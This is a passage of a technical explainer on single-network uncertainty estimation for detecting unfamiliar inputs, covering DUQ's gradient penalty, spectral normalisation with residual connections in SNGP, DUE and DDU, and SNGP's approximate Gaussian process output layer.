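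The loss falls as points move away from the wrong centroids, so the centroids tend to drift further apart with every batch. Van Amersfoort and colleagues prevent this with a standard penalty on large weights. With these changes, their RBF network was as accurate as a softmax network. Both reached 92.4% on FashionMNIST, and on CIFAR-10 DUQ without its gradient penalty reached 94.2%, compared with 94.1% for softmax.

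None of this controls where the network maps unfamiliar inputs. The loss pulls images of cats towards the cat centroid, but an image of a house number can land there too.

### Penalising a gradient that is too small

To discourage this, DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the loss:

λ · ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 )²

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the input, a list of numbers saying how fast the sum of the kernels changes as each pixel changes. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. This penalty is two-sided, because it grows whether the gradient is larger or smaller than 1. The one-sided version punishes only large gradients:

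λ · max( 0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 )

If the squared gradient norm is 3, the two-sided penalty is 4λ and the one-sided penalty is 2λ. If it is 0.2, the two-sided penalty is 0.64λ and the one-sided penalty is zero. A network whose output doesn't depend on its input has a gradient of zero everywhere, so its one-sided penalty is also zero.

In bi-Lipschitz terms, the one-sided penalty encourages only smoothness, while the two-sided penalty is meant to encourage sensitivity too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried penalising the gradients of the features and of the separate kernel values, but found that penalising the gradient of the summed kernels worked best.

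Minimising either penalty takes two rounds of backpropagation, the procedure that applies the chain rule backwards through a network. The first round computes how the kernel sum changes with each pixel. The second computes how the size of that gradient changes with each weight, so that training can adjust the weights. For a toy network g(x) = wx, the first round gives the gradient w. With λ = 1, the two-sided penalty is then (w² − 1)², and the second round gives its derivative with respect to w, which is 4w(w² − 1). At w = 0.5 this derivative is −1.5, so gradient descent increases w and makes the network more sensitive. In DUQ, the extra computation makes each pass through the training data take almost four times as long.

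Drucker and LeCun introduced this technique in 1992 under the name "double backpropagation". They pushed the gradient towards zero to improve generalisation, whereas DUQ has to increase the gradient when it is small.

The target of 1 comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and a second evaluates them. In a variant called the Wasserstein GAN, the second network must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani et al., 2017) enforced with a gradient penalty. Only gradient norms above 1 violate this requirement, but Gulrajani and colleagues chose the two-sided penalty, which also penalises norms below 1, because it seemed to work slightly better. In a comparison across many architectures, the two-sided penalty scored better 100 times and the one-sided penalty 77 times. The difference was not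 statistically significant, and they thought the one-sided penalty would probably do better in some other settings.

Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnicov soon argued for the one-sided version in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017). In their experiments, it made training more stable and less sensitive to the choice of λ. GANs don't need the lower bound that DUQ's two-sided penalty is meant to enforce, so these results aren't evidence against DUQ's choice. But they do mean that the GAN literature provides little support for using a two-sided penalty to prevent collapse.

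### Why the penalty doesn't guarantee sensitivity

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has gradient (1, 0) at every point, so its gradient norm is always 1 and the two-sided penalty is zero. But the function does not depend on x₂, so it misses the abnormal reading of 1,000 from the earlier toy problem, which is the kind of failure the penalty should prevent.

The penalty is limited because a gradient describes only how steeply a function rises in its steepest direction. A small step at right angles to the gradient leaves the output unchanged to first order. With two inputs, there is one such direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so a network can satisfy the penalty at each image by being sensitive along one direction and insensitive, to first order, along the other 3,071.

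Penalising the derivatives of all the features, instead of those of a single output, would not be enough either. These derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, and a penalty that pushes its overall size towards a target can still let it map some directions to zero. The lower half of the bi-Lipschitz condition rules this out, because it requires the Jacobian's smallest singular value to stay above zero.

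Another limitation is that a gradient penalty takes effect only at the sampled points and leaves much of the input space unchecked, as *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out. DUQ evaluates its penalty at training images, but OOD detection depends on how the network behaves away from them. For example, sin x has slope 1 at 0 and 4π, so if those are the training inputs, a penalty on deviations from slope 1 is zero. A new input at 2π nevertheless gets the value 0, the same as both training inputs, even though it is more than six units from either.

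van Amersfoort and colleagues are open about the first of these gaps. They call their explanation "speculative", note that the penalty has no effect on directions orthogonal to the gradient, and concede that collapse still seems mathematically possible. Their case for the two-sided penalty is that it worked in their experiments.

The shape of the kernel may be part of the reason. Each kernel peaks at its centroid, where its slope is zero. If all cats landed exactly on the cat centroid and far from the others, the kernel sum would have almost no gradient there, and the two-sided penalty would be close to λ, its value for a constant function. The two-sided penalty therefore discourages a class from collapsing completely onto its centroid, though it doesn't have to move the images far. For a single feature that changes one-for-one with the input and a length scale of 0.1, the slope is already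 about 1 at a distance of 0.01 from the centroid, where the kernel is still 0.995. The one-sided penalty doesn't discourage collapse because it is zero at the peak. The kernel's shape explains how the two-sided penalty could keep some variation within each class, but not why that variation should include whatever distinguishes a house number from a cat.

### The results in 2020

The first test was the two-moons problem, on which a deep ensemble had been confident far from the data. DUQ with the two-sided penalty was certain on the two crescents and uncertain everywhere else, including the gap between them. Without a penalty, it remained certain very far from the data. The one-sided penalty at λ = 1 did not improve this, and regions of high certainty still extended beyond the crescents.

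This is the most direct evidence that the lower side of the penalty matters, but it consists of coloured maps of one toy problem. Sensitivity is also easier to enforce there than with images, because the gradient covers one of only two directions and the training points fill much of the relevant part of the plane.

On images, van Amersfoort and colleagues compared DUQ with softmax networks that shared its feature extractor, a three-layer convolutional network for FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They obtained these AUROCs:

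| Method | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with the two-sided penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |

On FashionMNIST, DUQ's AUROC was more than 0.09 higher than the ensemble's, but the penalty contributed little to this gain. The distance-based output layer alone raised the AUROC to 0.948, and the penalty added 0.007, no more than the standard deviation between training runs.

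The CIFAR-10 results are almost the reverse. The new output layer made detection worse than with softmax, and the penalty, with λ = 0.5, added 6.6 points. More than two thirds of that gain only offset the loss from the output layer, so the complete method beat a plain softmax network by just 2.1 points and fell slightly short of the ensemble. The penalty also lowered accuracy by one percentage point, to 93.2%, compared with 95.2% for the ensemble.

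van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the penalty matters more on CIFAR-10 because its classes are more varied. Cats differ from one another more than pictures of trousers do, so pulling them all to one point requires the network to discard more information. With the penalty, most CIFAR-10 test images had kernel values close to 1, while the values for house numbers were spread evenly over the whole range. Many house numbers were therefore easy to reject, but some still landed near a centroid.

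They also ran a test closer to practical use, in which they mixed familiar and unfamiliar test images, discarded the most uncertain ones, and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every prediction on an unfamiliar image as wrong. DUQ did better than the ensemble on FashionMNIST mixed with MNIST, even though the ensemble was more accurate on FashionMNIST alone (93.6% against 92.4%). The two were about equal on CIFAR-10 mixed with SVHN.

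A likelihood-ratio method, which uses generative models of the images, had already done at least as well as DUQ on both dataset pairs, scoring 0.994 on FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.930 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But it needs much larger models and doesn't classify the images. DUQ's main attraction was that it came close to a five-network ensemble on CIFAR-10 with one network and one forward pass.

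DUQ is still used as a baseline. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, includes it with the length scale of 0.1 and λ of 0.5 from the CIFAR-10 experiment, along with a centroid momentum of 0.999.

### Trouble with more classes and deeper networks

Other groups have struggled to repeat DUQ's success on harder tasks. Postels and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100 or on semantic segmentation of street scenes, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. They attribute the CIFAR-100 failure to noisy centroids, since the dataset has only 600 images for each of its 100 classes.

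A batch of 128 images, the size used for CIFAR-10, contains about 13 images of each class. With a hundred classes it would contain 1.3 of each on average, and more than a quarter of batches would have no image of a given class. The moving average should smooth out much of this noise, because a momentum of 0.999 averages over roughly a thousand batches. Raising the momentum would reduce the noise further, but the centroids would then lag more behind features that are still changing.

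Even on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DUQ reached an AUROC of only 0.843 in their experiments, compared with 0.937 for an ensemble. They chose λ by validation loss, and the best value was 0, so their result seems to describe DUQ without its gradient penalty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had found a similar AUROC of 0.861 for that version, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Choosing λ by validation loss will often rule out a penalty that reduces accuracy, regardless of its effect on detection.

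Liu and colleagues, who developed SNGP, blame the two-sided penalty, which they report can make the training of deep residual networks unstable and restricts the network too much on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100. They tested the penalty with SNGP's Gaussian process output layer instead of the RBF layer, which they considered difficult to scale to a hundred classes.

They also trained a network with the same output layer but no regulariser, to isolate the penalty's effect. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the AUROC for detecting SVHN from 0.964 to 0.939. In those trained on CIFAR-100, it lowered the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.777 and accuracy from 80.3% to 79.7%. It hardly affected how well networks trained on one CIFAR dataset detected the other. They left DUQ out of the ImageNet experiments because they found it difficult to scale.

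These figures count against the gradient penalty as a general tool, but they don't refute the 2020 result. A Gaussian process layer has no class kernels, so the penalty can't act on their sum as it does in DUQ. If part of DUQ's gain came from keeping images away from the peaks of those kernels, there is no reason to expect the same gain with a Gaussian process layer. The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 is also small for a network that is supposedly over-constrained.

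*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) provides some evidence on whether the centroids or the penalty cause the failures. It reports that training DUQ with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet did not produce a model of reasonable quality. The researchers suspected the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation. They first trained DUQ's output layer on top of an already trained feature extractor, and after careful tuning they managed to train the whole network together.

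On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, this version of DUQ reached an average AUROC of 0.887, well above the 0.829 of an ensemble and close to the 0.896 of DDU. DUQ can therefore work with a hundred moving centroids. The penalty seems the more likely cause of the poor performance, although the team also adjusted the length scale, momentum and learning rate, any of which could have helped. Results still varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.063, about four times that of DDU.

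## Preserving distances with residual connections and spectral normalisation

SNGP, DUE and DDU constrain a network's weights instead of penalising its gradients. A gradient penalty acts only at the inputs where training evaluates it, but a limit on the weights holds for every input, including those far from the training data.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin et al., 2020), which introduced SNGP, also argues against DUQ's two-sided penalty in networks with residual connections. If a block computes x + g(x) and the penalty pushes its slope towards 1, the easiest solution is for g to have a slope of zero, so that the block just copies its input.

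Their alternative uses spectral normalisation to limit how much each weight matrix can stretch distances, and adds a residual connection so that this limit also restricts how much distances can shrink.

### Spectral normalisation as an algorithm

After each training step, the algorithm estimates the largest singular value of a weight matrix W. If the estimate λ exceeds the spectral norm bound c, the algorithm replaces W with (c/λ)W.

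Computing every singular value of a large matrix at every step would be slow, so the algorithm uses power iteration. It multiplies a vector by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round increases the share of the vector that lies along the direction W stretches most, so the vector gradually turns towards that direction. The algorithm estimates the largest singular value as the factor by which W stretches the vector.

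If W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, it stretches a starting vector with two equal coordinates by a factor of 2.236. One round of power iteration multiplies the vector's coordinates by 9 and 1, and W stretches the new vector by 2.984. After a second round, the factor is 2.9998. Liu and colleagues found one round per training step sufficient. The weights change little between steps, so an implementation can keep the vector from the previous step and refine it.

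With c = 2, the algorithm multiplies the whole matrix by 2/3, and the singular values become 2 and 0.67. In a layer without a residual connection, this makes merging slightly worse, because two inputs that differ by 3 in the second coordinate now have outputs 2 apart instead of 3. The ratio between the singular values is still 3, so the matrix distorts relative distances as much as before. Spectral normalisation alone therefore provides smoothness but no sensitivity.

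Power iteration can underestimate the largest singular value but never overestimate it, so errors in the estimate always loosen the constraint. If power iteration had stopped at 2.236 in the example, spectral normalisation would have multiplied W by 2/2.236 and left a largest singular value of 2.68, above the bound of 2.

### How a residual connection adds a lower bound

Take a block h(x) = x + g(x), and suppose that g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, where α is less than 1. For two inputs x and x′, the difference between the outputs is

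h(x) − h(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

Call the distance between the inputs d. The first bracket is a vector of length d, and the second is a vector of length at most αd. By the triangle inequality, their sum is longest when they point the same way and shortest when they point in opposite directions, so

(1 − α) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α) ‖x − x′‖

With α = 0.5, two inputs that are 10 apart have outputs between 5 and 15 apart. For the outputs to be the same, g would have to contribute a difference of 10 in the opposite direction, but it can contribute at most 5.

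If g consists of one weight matrix followed by a ReLU, a spectral norm below 1 satisfies the condition, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. If the matrix multiplies a coordinate by −1, the block leaves positive values of that coordinate unchanged but maps every negative value to 0. For example, −2 becomes −2 + 2 = 0. Spectral normalisation with c = 0.9 changes the factor to −0.9, so −2 becomes −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 and different negative values stay distinct.

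Liu and colleagues state the result for α ≤ 1, but at α = 1 the lower bound is zero, and if g(x) = −x, the residual block x + g(x) sends every input to the same point. Their proof correctly assumes α < 1.

van Amersfoort and colleagues show the effect on the two blobs of points that an unconstrained network had flattened onto a line. With residual connections and spectral normalisation, the points of the surrounding grid kept their relative distances, and the starred point no longer landed on top of a class.

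### Ten blocks in a row

The outputs of one block are the inputs of the next, so the factors multiply. A stack of n blocks satisfies

(1 − α)ⁿ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ⁿ ‖x − x′‖

For ten blocks this gives the following limits:

| α | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,049 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 | 6 trillion |

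At α = 0.5, the stack can shrink one distance to a thousandth of its size and stretch another 58-fold. It can't map two different inputs to exactly the same features, so perfect collapse is impossible. But a detector also needs new inputs to end up further from the training data than familiar ones, and the bound guarantees this only if they start out more than 59,049 times as far away as the familiar ones.

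For CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers only exact copies of training images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no two images are more than √3072, or about 55, apart, so a familiar test image would have to lie within 0.00094 of a training image for the guarantee to apply. Changing a single colour value by the smallest step that an 8-bit image allows already moves the image by 0.0039.

The bound describes the worst case, and typical behaviour can be much better. To shrink a distance to a thousandth, every block has to oppose the difference between the two inputs at full strength. If all the blocks did this for every pair of inputs, the features would be a thousand times smaller, but the order of distances would stay the same. Shrinkage is a problem only if the network shrinks some distances and stretches others. If each block instead added a change at right angles to the current difference, again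 at full strength, ten blocks would stretch the distance by a factor of only 3.05.

At α = 0.9, even the guarantee that different inputs have different features can fail in practice. Two inputs that are 1 apart may have features only 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The gap between adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 is about a thousand times larger, so rounding can make the two features identical.

A small α makes the bounds tight but restricts what the network can compute. When the input is a single number and α is below 1, every block is an increasing function, so a stack of any depth is also increasing.

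### Where the idea comes from

Both parts are older than SNGP. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues introduced spectral normalisation for GANs in 2018 to keep the discriminator from becoming too steep. That same year, Bartlett, Evans and Long studied networks made of blocks close to the identity, and Liu and colleagues credit them with the two-sided bound.

In *Invertible Residual Networks* (2019), Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues combined residual connections with spectral normalisation to build a network whose inputs can be recovered from its outputs. When g has a Lipschitz constant below 1, each output y = x + g(x) comes from exactly one input x. To find x, one starts with y as the guess and repeatedly replaces the guess with y − g(guess).

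For example, let g(x) = 0.5x and y = 3, so the right answer is 2. The first guess is 3, and the next four are 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.0625. The error halves each time because the Lipschitz constant of g is 0.5.

Running a network backwards requires a positive lower bound, because two inputs with the same output could not be told apart from that output. It also requires as many output dimensions as input dimensions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that reversible networks avoid every operation that reduces the size of the image, use much more memory and can be hard to train. For DUE, they chose spectral normalisation with ordinary residual networks because it was much more efficient to compute.

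Liu and colleagues applied the weight constraint from Behrmann and colleagues to uncertainty, which they believe nobody had done before. However, they dropped both requirements that make the constraint work. Their image networks reduce the number of dimensions, and their limit on the weights is far above 1.

### The bounds that SNGP, DUE and DDU use

The three methods use these values of c:

| Method | Task | Layers with a bound | c |
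|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | Convolutions | 6 |
| SNGP | CLINC, requests typed to a digital assistant | One dense layer of the language model BERT | 0.95 |
| SNGP | Sorting DNA sequences by type of bacteria | One convolution and one dense layer | 10 |
| DUE | CIFAR-10 | Convolutions and batch normalisation | 3 |
| DDU | Dirty-MNIST | Convolutions | 3 |

For the image tasks, c is at least 3. With c = 6, the formula gives a lower bound of 1 − 6 = −5, which rules nothing out because distances are never negative. The function g(x) = −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, well within the constraint, yet it makes the residual block x + g(x) map every input to zero.

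The theorem does not apply to this dense layer, despite the value of 0.95, because the layer has no residual connection around it. The bound limits how much the layer can stretch distances but does not prevent it from merging distinct inputs. Liu and colleagues left BERT's other layers unchanged because they found that its pretraining already preserved distances well and that more regularisation might harm it.

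Liu and colleagues describe the DNA model as a plain sequence of a convolution, a pooling layer and dense layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it either. Adding spectral normalisation to its Gaussian process version still raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar bacteria from 0.654 to 0.672. If that small gain is real, it must come from something other than the residual bound.

None of SNGP's five benchmark tasks meets the theorem's conditions. The closest match is a pair of toy problems with two-dimensional inputs, for which Liu and colleagues used 12 residual layers of 128 units each. An initial layer expands the input to 128 dimensions, and the dimension then stays constant. With a Gaussian process output but no spectral normalisation, the uncertainty still depended heavily on the distance from the decision boundary. Adding spectral normalisation made the uncertainty rise away from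 the data on all sides, much as it did for a Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs.

Liu and colleagues chose c by its effect on the model's predictions, and in their journal article they recommend the smallest value that retains the original model's performance. For dense layers, values between 0.95 and 1 were small enough to preserve distances without hurting predictions. Convolutional layers needed larger values, which they attribute to an imprecise estimate of the norm and to interference from batch normalisation and dropout. The nominal values of 6 in SNGP and 3 in DUE therefore aren't directly comparable, so DUE's constraint isn't necessarily twice as strong.

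### Other gaps between the theorem and real networks

Lowering c below 1 would not make the theorem apply to an image network, because several other parts of the network also violate its assumptions.

The papers write g as one matrix followed by a nonlinearity, but each of the 12 residual blocks in the Wide ResNet that SNGP and DUE use on CIFAR-10 contains two convolutions, whose Lipschitz constants multiply. Two layers at 0.95 give 0.90, still below 1, but two at 3 give 9 and two at 6 give 36. Even without counting batch normalisation, a block with a constant of 9 could stretch a distance by a factor of 10, and 12 such blocks by 10¹². The lower bound then no longer rules out distances collapsing to zero.

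Batch normalisation divides each channel (one of the feature maps that a convolution produces) by its standard deviation and multiplies the result by a learned scale. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the scale is 1, this stretches differences in the channel tenfold. van Amersfoort and colleagues measured the stretch factors in 15 Wide ResNets trained without spectral normalisation. About 95% of the channels had a factor above 1, and some layers reached about 12.

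Batch normalisation can also cancel spectral normalisation completely. If spectral normalisation multiplies a convolution's weights by 2/3, the outputs and their standard deviation both shrink to 2/3 of their size. A batch normalisation layer that comes next divides the outputs by their standard deviation, which undoes the scaling. In a Wide ResNet, batch normalisation follows the first convolution of every block, so SNGP's bound on that convolution has almost no effect on what the block computes. The bound matters for the second convolution, whose output goes directly into the residual sum.

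DUE closes this gap by bounding the batch normalisation layers too. If a layer's largest factor is 10 and the bound is 3, DUE multiplies the layer's learned scales by 0.3. This gives the whole network a finite upper bound but doesn't restore the lower bound.

In the original ResNet design, a ReLU follows the addition, so the block computes ReLU(x + g(x)). If the sum is −3 for one input and −5 for another, both become 0. For DDU, Mukhoti and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to 0. The two sums then become −0.03 and −0.05, which are distinct but a hundred times closer together.

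When a block halves the height and width of its input, it can't add the input to the smaller output directly. A standard ResNet shrinks the input with a strided 1×1 convolution, which reads only the top-left pixel of each 2×2 patch. The shortcut therefore gives the same output for the patches (5, 1, 2, 3) and (5, 9, 8, 7), and only g can produce different outputs for them.

Mukhoti and colleagues use average pooling for the shortcut instead, and report that this improves the uncertainty estimates without reducing accuracy. Every pixel now has some influence, and the two patches give 2.75 and 7.25. But averaging still turns four numbers into one, so different patches can give the same output. For example, (5, 1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1, 5) both average 2.75.

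The journal version of the theorem explicitly requires the inputs and features to have the same number of dimensions, but the Wide ResNet produces fewer features than the image has pixels. Much of the reduction happens in the last step. The final block produces 640 maps of 8 by 8 values, or 40,960 numbers, and average pooling replaces each map with its mean. Rearranging the 64 values within a map therefore does not change the 640 features.

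Liu and colleagues point out that a map can approximately preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimension. Random projections do this with high probability for any fixed, finite set of points. But training favours directions that separate the training classes instead of producing a random projection, and the OOD inputs aren't in any set whose distances the network was built to preserve. Van Amersfoort and colleagues list downsampling as the main reason DUE's uncertainty has no guarantee.

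**Approximate norms for convolutions.** A convolution is also a matrix multiplication, but the matrix is huge because it repeats the same small filter for every position in the image. A common shortcut is to arrange the filter's weights in a small matrix and compute its norm instead.

This can give a value that is much too low. For example, a 3×3 filter of nine ones, applied to a single channel, has a norm of √9 = 3 when written as a matrix with one row and nine columns. But if every pixel of an image has the value 1, and the image wraps around at the edges so that the filter always covers nine pixels, the filter outputs 9 at every position. The convolution therefore stretches distances by a factor of up to 9, yet with c = 3 the algorithm would not rescale the filter.

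*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) shows that a Fourier transform gives all the singular values exactly for convolutions that wrap around. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) derives upper bounds that take less computation. One of them multiplies the norm of the small matrix by the square root of the filter's area. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 for the filter of ones, which is exact, but the bound can be too high for other filters.

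DUE and DDU use neither method. They apply power iteration exactly for 1×1 convolutions and use an approximation for larger ones. van Amersfoort and colleagues say this approximation gives a lower bound on the exact value, so the true norm may exceed c.

All these gaps are in what the proof can guarantee, and a network with c = 3 may still preserve distances fairly well. To cancel a difference exactly, g has to match it in every coordinate, and limiting the size of g leaves more of the original input in the sum. But this is only a plausible argument about typical behaviour, and training also pushes the network to discard whatever doesn't help classification.

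### Which parts of an image survive

In *Can convolutional resnets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), Smith, van Amersfoort and colleagues try to explain why the method might work despite these gaps. They argue that the usual proof relies on conditions that real networks don't meet, and replace it with a weaker claim about the low-frequency part of an image. Blurring an image removes its high frequencies, which are the fine details, and leaves its low frequencies, which are the broad areas of light and dark.

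A 2×2 patch shows why the distinction matters for downsampling. Suppose two patches differ smoothly, by 0.1 in every pixel. The distance between them is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2, and average pooling halves it to 0.1. Now suppose they differ in a fine checkerboard pattern, by +0.1 on one diagonal and −0.1 on the other. The distance is again 0.2, but average pooling reduces it to zero because the two patches have the same mean.

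The triangle inequality still gives a lower bound for the smooth difference. If a block adds g(x) to the pooled input and g has a Lipschitz constant of α, a smooth difference of length d leaves an output difference of at least (0.5 − α)d, which is positive if α is below 0.5. The same argument gives no protection for the checkerboard, because its pooled difference is zero. Restricting attention to smooth differences is also limited as an explanation, since the bound is negative even for them when α is 9.

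According to Liu and colleagues, Smith and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances on the low-frequency portion of their input. Smith and colleagues supported this result with experiments, some of which relaxed the proof's assumptions to match the networks used in practice. They also gave a procedure that searches for counterexamples: pairs of images that are far apart but have nearly the same features.

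Mukhoti and colleagues cite this analysis to support the claim that spectral normalisation makes a network bi-Lipschitz. The claim is stronger than the analysis supports, because a bi-Lipschitz network would have to preserve differences at all frequencies.

The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because most of the pixel variation in natural photographs is at low frequencies. House numbers and animals, for example, differ in their broad layout, and preserving this layout could help a network distinguish them. But a finely woven fabric and a smooth surface of the same average colour differ almost entirely in high frequencies, so this result gives no reason to expect their features to differ.

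Low frequencies also include changes that a detector should ignore, such as the uniform brightening of a photograph. The analysis helps explain how a network can preserve some distances despite downsampling, but those distances need not be the ones that indicate novelty.

### Building both bounds into the network

A more direct approach is to design a network that satisfies both bounds whatever its weights are. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi proposed such a network in *A Provable Control of Sensitivity of Neural Networks through a Direct Parameterization of the Overall Bi-Lipschitzness* (2024). They choose L₁ and L₂ for the whole map in advance instead of multiplying the bounds of many blocks.

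Their construction uses convex functions, which curve upwards in every direction, like a bowl. If the curvature of such a function lies between L₁ and L₂ everywhere, its gradient is a bi-Lipschitz map with those constants. For example, the function F(x₁, x₂) = 0.25x₁² + x₂² has curvature 0.5 along x₁ and 2 along x₂. Its gradient, (0.5x₁, 2x₂), multiplies every distance by a factor between 0.5 and 2.

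The network must learn a flexible convex function while keeping its curvature within the limits. The lower limit is easy to enforce, because adding (L₁/2)‖x‖² to any convex function raises its curvature by L₁ in every direction. The upper limit is harder. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi enforce it with the Legendre–Fenchel transform, which turns a convex function with high curvature into one with low curvature, so a minimum curvature before the transform becomes a maximum curvature after it. For example, it turns 2x², which has curvature 4, into x²/8, which has curvature 1/4.

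This method removes the looseness of the residual bound. With ten residual blocks at α = 0.5, the ratio of the constants can be as high as 59,049, whereas with this method the designer can set it to 4. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi applied the method to several problems, including uncertainty estimation. Such experiments test the bi-Lipschitz condition more cleanly than those with SNGP, because the condition actually holds.

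Evaluating the transform requires solving an optimisation problem for each input, which takes more computation than an ordinary layer. The gradient of a single convex function is also restricted in the maps it can represent. For example, it can't rotate the plane by 90 degrees, because moving the input in any direction must move the output at least partly in the same direction. Composing several such maps avoids this restriction, but their constants then multiply, as they do in a stack of residual blocks.

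However it is parameterised, a network with a strict lower bound on distances needs at least as many features as the input has dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that means at least 3,072 features, and the output layer has to measure distances using all of them, including the many that are irrelevant to the classes.

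## Turning distances between features into an uncertainty score

Even a feature extractor that preserves distances perfectly can be useless for OOD detection if the output layer doesn't use them, as is the case with an ordinary linear layer. Suppose a two-class network has two features, with cats near (2, 0) and dogs near (−2, 0), and the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by twice the first feature. For a typical cat, the difference is 4 and the confidence is 0.98. The network is also 0.98 confident that an input at (2, 50) is a cat, although that input is about 50 units from every cat.

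### Four versions of one network

Liu and colleagues show this on the two-moons problem. They trained a small residual network with and without spectral normalisation, and with either a linear output layer or a Gaussian process:

| Spectral normalisation | Output layer | Behaviour away from the crescents |
|---|---|---|
| No | Linear | Confident; the features of new and training points lie close together |
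| Yes | Linear | Still confident, although the features are better separated |
| No | Gaussian process | Less confident in general, but still confident in places, especially near a cluster of OOD points |
| Yes | Gaussian process | Uncertain |

The second row is the most informative because it shows that better features don't help a linear layer. The figure in the 2020 conference paper had no equivalent row. The third row shows the reverse problem, where a distance-based output layer measures distances that the feature extractor has distorted.

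The comparison consists of confidence maps for one toy problem. Its feature plots use t-SNE, which places points in the plane so that neighbours stay together but often distorts longer distances. The plots can suggest that points have merged but can't show that the network preserved distances.

### A Gaussian process with one training point

A Gaussian process models an unknown function's value at every input as a random variable. Before the model is fitted to data, each value has mean 0 and variance 1, and similar inputs tend to have similar values. The measure of similarity is usually an RBF kernel like DUQ's, exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two feature vectors in units of the length scale.

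Suppose the only training point has the value 1, measured without noise. At distance d from it, the predicted mean is exp(−d²/2) and the variance is 1 − exp(−d²):

| Feature distance | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

At distance 3 from the training point, the model almost returns to its initial guess. A linear layer does not behave this way. But if the network maps a house number to exactly the same features as the training point, the distance is 0, and the Gaussian process assigns zero variance to an input that was not in its training data.

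Doubling the length scale lowers the variance at distance 1 from 0.63 to 0.22. The variance also levels off as distance grows, so it is nearly the same at a distance of 3 as at 300.

With N training points, the exact Gaussian process calculation inverts an N × N matrix of similarities. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and doubling the number of images multiplies the computation by eight. The exact formula also does not apply to classification, because the labels are classes instead of measured values. SNGP and DUE approximate the Gaussian process in different ways, while DDU does not use one.

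### SNGP's output layer

SNGP replaces the similarity matrix with a list of random features. It passes the network's features h through D cosines,

φ_i = √(2/D) · cos(w_i · h + b_i)

where training never changes the weights w_i, drawn from a normal distribution, or the offsets b_i, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π. Liu and colleagues use 1,024 cosines for images.

The inner product of two such lists approximates the RBF kernel. Multiplying two cosines with the same weights and offset gives one term that depends on the difference between the two inputs and another that averages to zero over the random offsets. The first term averages to exp(−d²/2) over the random weights.

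The approximation's relative error is largest for distant inputs. Their true similarity is almost zero, but an estimate using 1,024 cosines is typically off by about 0.03 in either direction. In a one-dimensional regression test, this layer closely matched an exact Gaussian process, except for some periodic ripples.

The logits are then linear in the cosines, with one trainable weight vector β per class, and the network trains by ordinary gradient descent. Because a cosine stays between −1 and 1, the logits stay bounded however far the features move, unlike those of a linear layer.

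**The Laplace approximation.** So far the layer gives logits but no variances. To get them, SNGP asks how precisely the training data determine β. The Laplace approximation treats the uncertainty about β as a normal distribution centred on the trained value, with a spread that depends on how sharply the loss curves there. For two classes, the inverse of its covariance matrix, called the precision matrix, is

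Σ⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

The sum is over the training images, where φ_i is the list of all cosines for image i and p_i is the predicted probability of one class. The variance of a new input's logit is φᵀΣφ, which is small if many training images have cosines similar to the new input's.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), images that the network classifies with near certainty do little to lower the variance around them. For example, if a single random feature equals 1 for 100 training images and the network gives each image a probability of 0.9, the precision is 1 + 100 × 0.09 = 10 and the variance is 0.1. If it gives each a probability of 0.999, the precision is only 1.1 and the variance is 0.91. When Liu and colleagues show that the layer behaves like a Gaussian process, they assume a squared loss, for which every image counts equally.

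SNGP builds the precision matrix during the final epoch (the last pass through the training data), because a matrix built while the features were still changing quickly would be out of date. It starts from the identity matrix, adds each batch's contribution, and inverts the result once at the end. Strictly, one should also freeze the feature extractor during this epoch, but Liu and colleagues found that freezing it made no significant difference.

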